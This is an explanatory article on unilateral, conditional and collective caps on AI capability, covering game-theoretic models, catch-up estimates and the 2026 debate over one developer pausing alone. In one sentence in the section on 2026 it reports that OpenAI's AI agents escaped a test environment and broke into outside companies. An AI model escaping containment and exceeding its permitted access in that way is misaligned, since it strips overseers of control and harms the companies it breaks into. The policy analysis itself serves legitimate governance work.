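# Unilateral, conditional and collective caps on AI capability among competing developers

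## What is a capability cap, and how do unilateral, conditional and collective caps differ?

A capability cap is a limit on how capable an AI system a developer may build or use. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete to build the strongest general-purpose AI systems, and many of their senior staff worry that these systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to understand and control them. A cap would give developers more time for safety research. Carlsmith (2026) makes the basic case for this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, arguing that developers who have too little time for that research at one stage may build something at the next stage that they cannot control.

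A developer that limits its AI's capability may lose customers, staff and influence to rivals that don't, and if those rivals take less care, its restraint may leave the world no safer. A proposal for a cap therefore has to specify both where the limit lies and whether it depends on what rivals do.

### Frontier, cap, pause and pacing

The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, together with the developers who build them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a game-theoretic paper about two competing firms, models it as $\max\{A_{1t}, A_{2t}\}$, where $A_{1t}$ and $A_{2t}$ are the firms' capabilities at time $t$. A pause by the firm that is behind therefore doesn't move the frontier. The public doesn't always see the most capable systems; in April 2026, they included Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had built but not released. Axios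 reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

Developers or governments can set a capability cap by tests, by training compute (the amount of computation used to build a system) or by a halt at the present level. OpenAI's safety policy sets a cap by tests. It defines a "critical" tier of risk, and the company has pledged to pause development at that tier until it can build better controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

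A pause is a cap at the level already reached, usually for a limited time. The best-known proposal for one is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. More than 30,000 people signed it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). A pause does not remove the danger from existing systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are ahead of safety research continue to pose a risk while firms pause, until the research catches up.

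Pacing means limiting how fast capability rises, without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed it in September 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes it from halting training. Two months later Anthropic adopted a version. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*). Parekh also cites Reuters' observation that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

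Pacing can be hard to distinguish from a short pause, as when a developer goes six weeks without a training run. A pause needs only a rule against going further, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting", while pacing also needs somebody to judge when the next step is safe. Carlsmith expects this to be much harder between countries, since international evaluators might have to see the algorithms that each country most wants to keep secret.

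### From acting alone to a treaty

The forms of restraint below run from the least to the most dependent on other parties.

| Form | Who must act first | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral cap | The developer itself | The same developer, whenever it likes |
| Limited unilateral pause | The developer itself | The same developer, if rivals have not followed within the stated time |
| Conditional commitment | The rivals named in the promise | Any of those rivals, by advancing again |
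| Agreement among companies | All the parties, together | Any party, by leaving |
| Law | A legislature | The legislature or a court, but no developer |
| Treaty | Several governments, together | Any government, by withdrawing |

A unilateral cap is one that a developer or country keeps whatever its rivals do. In late 2026 the idea got the acronym SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and was publicly disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, treats stopping as the obvious default for anyone building something that might kill everyone, and puts the burden of argument on those who continue. Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company that stops alone can define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

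Irving prefers a limited unilateral pause, which one developer starts alone and ends if rivals don't follow. During the pause, its researchers would work on safety and products. Countries could do the same. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

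A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back only if named rivals do the same. A competitor clause, which makes a company's duties under its safety policy depend on what competitors do, is similar. A company that makes a conditional commitment gives up nothing until others move, but Irving doubts that such a commitment is any easier to obtain than a unilateral one. The company has to decide later, on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, whether the condition has been met, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Companies may also all make the promise and then wait for one another to act first.

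Agreements, laws and treaties all aim at a mutual cap, which several competitors keep together. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes a campaign centred on SURA, would most like a pause that includes governments. Failing that, he would like the most safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

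A law binds the companies it covers, including those that would never have agreed to a cap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

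Some people favour a treaty because a national law does not bind foreign developers. *First look* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Lifland favours an international approach because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China.

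### The basic game

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can help explain why these forms differ. In a simple case, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or advance. Each developer ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the tables, A's rank comes first in each cell.

The usual picture of AI competition is the prisoner's dilemma:

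| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A advances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by advancing. A therefore does better by advancing, whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both advance and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

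An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual advance is an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to holding back would fall from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by advancing. Talking alone doesn't help, since both developers can understand the situation, regret it, and still advance.

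In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the prisoner's dilemma to represent the view that nations should race. The argument depends on giving advancing alone the top rank of 4, which they trace to a belief that the winner will gain enough superiority to dominate everyone else. They doubt this because rivals could steal the leader's model, copy its outputs or sabotage its data centres, and a hurried winner might lose control of its own system. They therefore lower the value of advancing alone to equal that of mutual restraint, so advancing is no longer always the better choice.

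Lowering it slightly further produces the assurance game, also called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare catches nothing.

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A advances** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3 and the 4 have changed places. If B holds back, A now gets 4 by holding back and 3 by advancing, so A holds back. If B advances, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by advancing, so A advances. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both advance. Once both are holding back, neither has any reason to start advancing.

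In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence is a game of this sort. They think victory would be worth less than a world in which nobody races, because a race could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a handful of people power over the winning country.

Mutual restraint in the assurance game is still fragile. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for advancing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Let $p$ be the probability that developer A assigns to developer B holding back. A's expected payoff is $10p$ from holding back and $2p + (1-p)$ from advancing, so holding back is better if $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. But if being left behind is a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, A needs to be about 58% sure that B will hold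 back. B makes the same calculation about A, so a developer that intends to hold back may still advance because it suspects that its rival doesn't trust it.

This problem closely resembles what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one party's steps to make itself safer make its rivals less safe, and they respond in kind. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would abstain if it could bring the 20% below 10%, but racing raises that figure by convincing its rival that it must race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the belief in an inevitable race could in this way become self-fulfilling.

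The forms of restraint work very differently in the two games. If A visibly stops first in the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 by stopping too and 4 by advancing, so B advances and A gets its worst outcome. In the assurance game, B gets 4 by stopping too and 3 by advancing, so B stops. A limited unilateral pause is therefore partly a test of which game the developers are in, and if they are in the prisoner's dilemma, A spends a while in last place.

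A conditional commitment can work in either game if it is binding. Suppose A must do whatever B does. In the prisoner's dilemma, B then chooses between mutual restraint (3) and a mutual race (2), so it holds back. A would gain by breaking the promise once B had complied, which is not true in the assurance game. A law changes the payoffs. A large enough penalty for advancing turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, and a larger one makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does.

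Some rivalries fit neither table. In the game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 points per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Game theorists call this ordering deadlock. If the players ignore the risk of disaster, they have no reason to want a mutual cap. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety therefore gives a higher expected score once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Researchers use more elaborate race models to study where such thresholds lie for real developers.

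### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies; Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun human control, and that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international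 effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the option would exist, but did not ask anyone to stop. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a message that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the statement is equally consistent with an assurance game. Players in either game would rather slow down together than race together, and the statement doesn't show whether the companies would still prefer to win alone if they could.

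## What happens to the frontier if one leading developer stops alone?

The most common objection to a unilateral cap is that it cedes the frontier to someone less careful. Anthropic uses a version of this argument in its safety policy. The objection combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Rivals keep advancing. This depends on how much of their progress comes from their own research and how much from copying the developer that stopped.
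- They pass the developer that stopped. This depends on the size of its lead and how quickly they can close it.
- They are less careful. This needs a comparison between the developer that stopped and whoever takes its place.
- The careful developer loses its influence, and its access to frontier systems for safety research. This matters most if research on slightly older systems is worth much less.

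Two common claims are that rivals would quickly overtake a developer that stopped and that they would be less careful, but these claims rarely hold equally well at the same time. If one American company stopped, others would pass it quickly, but they might be about as careful. If all American companies stopped, the likely successor would be a Chinese developer with weaker safeguards, but it would need longer to catch up.

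### How long a halted leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the catch-up time, which is how long a follower country needs to reach a leading country that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the flow of ideas, methods and model outputs from the leader. In the simple version of the paper's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so diffusion slows as the gap narrows.

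Let $G$ be the capability gap, $a$ the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader halts,

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G).$$

Starting from a gap of $G_0$, the follower catches up after

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}.$$

$T^*$ is the catch-up time in months, and $u$ is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If $u$ is 4, diffusion from the leader supplied $u/(1+u)$, or 80%, of the follower's progress.

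The raw lead is the number of months by which the follower trails while both are moving. To keep pace, the follower must gain $a + \delta G_0$ in capability each month, which makes the raw lead equal to $G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

$$\frac{T^*}{\text{raw lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

Gan's follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, so $u$ is about 4.3 and the ratio is about 2.05. The follower therefore takes about 12 months to erase a six-month lead. It closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months but needs another six for the remaining 31%, because it slows to about a fifth of its original speed by the end. In the full model, the follower's own research accelerates because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Gan fits $\delta$ at 10.6% a month in this version, and catch-up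 takes 12.0 months.

Nobody has directly measured the diffusion share, though. Gan calculated the 81% from the 12-month catch-up time and a raw lead of four to eight months, working out how much diffusion would make them consistent. Both inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are the researchers' own judgments. In the simple version, a four-month lead requires a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lead only 58%.

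If diffusion supplies less than 81%, the follower must be doing more research of its own to keep pace, and the leader has less time. Gan recalculates the catch-up time on this basis, keeping the lead at six months:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
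| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

In the last row, the follower has as much compute as the leader. The follower needs less than six months because it has more compute than the leader had at the same point.

### How large the real leads are

The bottom of that table is the better guide to what happens when a single company stops, because that company's closest rivals have plenty of compute and don't depend on copying it. Leads between such companies can be very short. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on it on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat that record 16 days later. The blogger scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI and Anthropic have followed almost the same trajectory on another index,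 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

A leading company that stopped alone would probably lose first place within weeks or a few months, even though release dates can hide some of its lead. For example, scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, an early version of Claude Mythos, about six weeks before the company announced it. The frontier would hardly slow down, since whoever is ahead sets it.

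The gap between the United States and China is wider. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that this contradicted estimates putting China six to 12 months behind. But the size of the gap depends on the test. scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's broader index. In difficult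 mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Some widely reported figures for the AI gap between the US and China are differences in test scores. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7%, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives 6%, citing a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June. Neither can be used in the catch-up formula, which needs a lead in months.

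Most estimates of the gap in months give the time since the American frontier was where the Chinese one is now. Someone deciding whether to stop needs to know how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which can be much longer. scaling01 projects that Chinese developers will match Mythos Preview roughly nine to 11 months after its announcement. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind closed models in early 2026, with a gap of 8 points. Gaining 8 points takes about seven months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year.

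Even a forward-looking estimate is not quite $T^*$, because it assumes that the leader keeps advancing and that the follower keeps learning from it. No leader has stopped for long enough to show what happens when one does. Estimates of catch-up time also depend heavily on their inputs. In Gan's simple formula, a five-month lead with 41% diffusion gives a catch-up time of about six months, while a nine-month lead with 81% diffusion gives about 18 months.

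### Does stopping slow the followers too?

The AI Futures Project argues that American pacing would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In Gan's model, a follower gradually runs out of new things to copy once the leader halts. This effect accounts for the increase from six months to 12 when diffusion supplies about 80% of progress, and it disappears when there is no diffusion.

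There is good reason to think that distillation happens, but much less evidence on how much it contributes. According to scaling01, Anthropic has several times traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies, and Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain this, but so would the general ease of following a known path or training aimed at well-known benchmarks. Scaling01's comparison also selected the two fastest-growing Chinese developers.

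Kimi K3's abilities are uneven. British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If so, copying may pass on everyday skills better than some dangerous ones, and a general capability index would understate the American lead in the skills that matter most for safety.

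The closest thing to an experiment on diffusion began in late 2026, with a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese developers' lag could grow to as much as nine months. A wider gap would be some evidence that diffusion had mattered, but American export controls on chips were also increasing the pressure on Chinese developers.

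The counterclaim is therefore plausible if the whole United States pauses, but weak if only one company does. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, Chinese developers could still distil OpenAI's. A company that stops training but keeps selling its best model also lets competitors keep distilling that model to catch up to its level. Better security would help in either case. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are so poorly protected against state hackers that, if they race, China might get superhuman AI almost as soon as they build it. It thinks slowing down while improving security could even enlarge the American lead.

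Stopping could also change rivals' incentives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe, with no copying between them. When all three race, each spends 50% of its compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35% because each gains less from speed with one fewer competitor, and the probability falls to 57%. A rule binding all three to the same low level would reduce it to 6%, so one company stopping alone achieves 27% of the reduction possible under the rule.

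Most of that reduction comes from the company's own restraint. On Gan's figures, the probability would fall to about 61% even if the other two didn't slow down, because one of three equally dangerous development programmes would have practically ended. The rivals' response lowers it by only about four more percentage points. A smaller amount of restraint could even make them speed up, if the prize is small relative to what each company would earn without winning it. Restraint by one company still helps considerably in this model, but the model assumes that all three are equally careful, which people who object to stopping alone dispute.

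### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader could also keep advancing at a reduced speed, $\nu$. In Gan's simple model the gap then moves towards

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}.$$

Let $a$ be the speed of the follower's own research. If $\nu$ is at least $a$, the follower never passes the leader, because diffusion stops helping once the two are level. If $\nu$ is below $a$, the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

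In Gan's full model, the leader keeps its lead if it spends at least about 0.86% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The 0.86% threshold is low because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the threshold rises with the square of the follower's own research speed. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 9% for a follower that gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, and about 25% for one that copies nothing.

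Staying ahead doesn't guarantee that the world is safer. Gan simulates a "takeoff" from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in virtually every field. At full speed this takes the leader 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, two more figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Several policies make the leader's own programme safer, but with the follower racing, the combined risk looks different:

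| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the other's danger | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute used for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute used for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Fixed compute shares: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| Limit on the risk incurred each month | 97% | 99% |
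| Using only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

If the follower is left out of the analysis, the monthly limit reduces the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models reduces it to 68%. If the follower is also racing, and the first to finish ends the danger from the other, both rules make the global risk higher than in an unrestricted race. They slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up. Fixed compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

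This complicates the case made by the AI Futures Project, which favours a risk limit as the ideal regime because it slows development late, when the project thinks extra time is most valuable. The project acknowledges in its proposal that spending more time at lower capability levels may be better when rivals can easily steal or distil models.

The table's two columns also differ sharply because, in the first, whoever finishes first somehow ends the danger from the other programme, for example with a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, even a well-used 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The cases for pausing alone and for winning a race therefore both depend on what the winner could do about a rival still developing dangerous AI.

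In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, because its compute kept growing during the halt and its research is much faster. A country might be able to keep adding compute while halted, but a company would have to persuade investors to keep paying for new data centres. Gan's models leave out any effect of a pause on investment.

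### Who takes over, and what the careful developer loses

Government tests support the claim that Chinese developers are less careful, at least about misuse. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped testers develop exploits and carry out offensive hacking without resistance. In 2025, CAISI found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models. These tests measure safeguards on released models, so they don't show how carefully a developer would handle a system that might escape its control. Many rankings of American companies by carefulness would be even harder to establish.

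In Gan's model, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk if both countries' programmes run to completion. The risk falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader did before the pause, and to 47% if it instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A developer that stops can influence this by publishing its safety work, even if it is no longer at the frontier.

A leading developer that stopped alone would lose some commercial influence. In Gan's three-company model, a company that arrives a year behind two evenly matched rivals has about a 17% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. Gan chose the strength of this effect to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the 17% figure is only illustrative. Influence over governments and other developers is harder to model, and a company that gave up revenue to stop might gain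 some of that influence.

A developer that stops loses only some of its access to frontier systems. It still has its own best model, including the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), and can retrain it. It can also pay to use rivals' newer models, but it usually can't inspect or retrain them. Research that requires inspecting or retraining models would therefore gradually fall behind the systems it was meant to make safe.

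How much this matters depends on whether lessons from older systems apply to newer ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a single developer that promises to limit its monthly risk and to reach each capability milestone no more than 12 months late. The deadline represents the developer's lead over a rival that is not modeled. To stay within the risk limit, the developer must make its final system about 57 times safer than it would be without new safety knowledge. At the assumed productivity, this takes about 17 months if all compute goes to safety research. The developer has at most 30 months, which is the 18 months a full-speed takeoff would take plus the 12 months of allowed delay.

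The developer could keep both promises by doing safety research first and then repeating the original development schedule. After a one-year delay its compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of it can do the work that originally took half. Even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as assumed, this kind of plan reduces the risk from 75% to 8%. Gan warns that nobody knows the true productivity, and the plan works less well if early research is less productive or its lessons become outdated. A year at a frozen frontier could therefore be very valuable or nearly wasted, depending on how productive the research is.

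Other people could do some of a halted developer's safety research. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* argues that in a negotiated pause lasting several years, many others would soon have models as good as those at the frozen frontier and could take over this work. If one developer stopped alone, outsiders would have models as good as its own even sooner, but rivals would already be building more capable ones.

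## Should a developer stop even when its rivals will not?

The leading companies usually say that a developer should not stop alone. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing. In July 2026 Axios described an industry consensus that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI suspended some of its work the following month, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

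The question became a public dispute in late 2026, when Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. Most participants think that AI might kill everyone, and many would like a global pause, but they disagree about what one company should do without such a pause. Some think the answer depends on whether stopping alone would make a disaster less likely. Others hold that building something that may kill everyone is wrong whatever rivals do, even if stopping alone would not reduce the risk.

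### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander defines SURA as the view that the only ethical course is to stop and raise awareness, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Mowshowitz quotes the definition in full. Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want) must stop even if it expects the others to keep racing. Its employees, including those who work on safety, must quit. It also requires a country that takes alignment seriously to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if that country expects China to continue.

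Alexander does want a pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause keeps explaining that China and the United States would both slow down, but an opponent misunderstands and keeps complaining about "unilateral pauses". According to Mowshowitz, by November Alexander believed that rationalists and effective altruists, two communities that have long worried about AI risk, had reached a consensus for stopping unilaterally.

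Alexander calls a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, breaks Plan C into four steps:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race now, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
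4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone complies. Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff worry about alignment. Alexander thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances depends on Plan C. If the careful companies stop and the careful employees resign, nobody will be left to carry it out. He thinks SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of other beliefs: that alignment is nearly hopeless, at least during a race; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; or that resignations help bring about a pause.

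Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is unlikely, and calls this Alexander's best point, but he disputes the trade-off. Plan C would suffer if every careful person left, but a campaign that persuades some of them might help both plans, and he expects that reasonable versions would. This seems a good answer for individual resignations, since one researcher's departure barely slows a company and may attract a lot of attention. It is a weaker answer for a whole company, because a leading developer's decision to stop is a large step, and Alexander's worry applies to it almost in full.

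Plan C has its own weak point at step 2. Until then, rivals can't tell a company that intends to pause later from one that doesn't, so they respond to both in the same way. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, concludes that Plan C is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, which holds that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on their pause.

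The size of the joint lead also depends on who joins. If all the leading American companies paused together, they could use the American lead over China, which is probably several months. If one of them stayed out, the rest might have a lead of only weeks. Plan C therefore needs either very broad agreement or a careful group that is well ahead of every other American developer, which no group yet is.

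### The limited unilateral pause

Irving thinks Alexander argues against a strawman, because nobody has to choose between racing and leaving the race for good. Irving prefers a limited unilateral pause. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capability research too, and invite other companies and governments to help improve its definition of the pause. It would move the affected staff to other work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if the other companies didn't follow.

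This largely answers the complaint that stopping would wreck Plan C. The company still has its researchers, its computers and a product to sell, so it can start competing again, although from further behind.

How much time a pause gains depends heavily on which work stops. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) while the rest of the company's research continued. The delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate. A company that paused only its big training runs would send a signal but gain very little time. To gain more, it would also have to pause small-scale research, which is harder to define and much harder for outsiders to check.

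Irving doubts that a conditional commitment is easier to ask for than a unilateral one, because somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met, even though any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop if its rivals do. Public statements by the companies' leaders illustrate the problem. According to *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Neither has said which others, or what would count as stopping.

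Irving's proposal partly shares this problem. When the time limit arrives, the company has to decide whether its rivals have also stopped, and the evidence can be just as ambiguous as it is under a conditional commitment. One rival might have suspended training but kept its researchers at work, and another might have promised to stop next month. But the company has already stopped by then, so at least one developer pauses for a while even if the evidence is unclear. Under a conditional commitment, the same ambiguity would leave every developer advancing.

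### When does stopping alone lower the risk?

The argument from consequences comes down to a short calculation. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody in the dispute has endorsed them. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if a developer continues, 5% if it stops and the others follow, and 25% if it stops and they don't. Let $p$ be the chance that they follow. If the developer stops, the risk in per cent is

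$$5p + 25(1-p) = 25 - 20p.$$

This is below 20 only if $p$ is above 25%. In general, with $r_C$ for the risk if the developer continues, $r_F$ if it stops and others follow, and $r_N$ if it stops and they don't, stopping lowers the risk when

$$p > \frac{r_N - r_C}{r_N - r_F}.$$

Suppose a time limit cuts the risk when rivals don't follow from 25% to 21%, because the developer soon resumes and loses only part of its lead. The threshold falls to 1/16, or about 6%. If the chance of being followed is 10%, an open-ended stop raises the risk from 20% to 23%, while a time-limited pause lowers it to 19.4%.

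Changing the other assumptions moves the threshold just as far:

| Assumption | Continue | Stop, followed | Stop, not followed | Chance of being followed must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| The pause has a time limit | 20% | 5% | 21% | 6% |
| The next leader is just as careful | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| The developer is much safer than its rivals | 10% | 5% | 25% | 75% |
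| A halt by everyone brings dangers of its own | 20% | 15% | 25% | 50% |

The drop to 21% is also an assumption, and a developer with a short lead may not achieve it. A developer a few weeks ahead would probably lose first place during a three-month pause. It would then have to regain the lead or hope that the new leader was about as careful.

A time limit could make rivals more or less likely to follow a stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival facing an open-ended stop gets its best outcome by advancing for as long as it likes, but under a limited pause that outcome lasts only until the limit expires. The rival is then back in a mutual race, which it likes less than mutual restraint. A rival that thinks ahead therefore has more reason to follow a limited pause. But a limited pause is also less alarming, so it may put less pressure on rivals. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*,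 also on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which Anthropic stops indefinitely and announces it immediately, to put as much pressure as possible on other companies. In the illustrative figures, if an open-ended stop had a 50% chance of being followed, a limited pause would be better if its own chance were above 37.5%.

### Where the disputants would change the numbers

They disagree about all of them, though the sharpest disagreements are over the chance of being followed and the risk if nobody follows.

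The LessWrong post on an Anthropic pause is the most optimistic that rivals would follow. It describes a scenario in which Anthropic stops capability work for three months, puts all its effort into safety, lets outsiders verify this and asks the others to join. It predicts that this would put "enormous pressure" on OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It acknowledges that Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might not follow, but argues that they couldn't catch up much in three months. A commenter replies that a unilateral pause is irreversible, that a company can try it only once, and that it has a very low chance of leading to a global pause.

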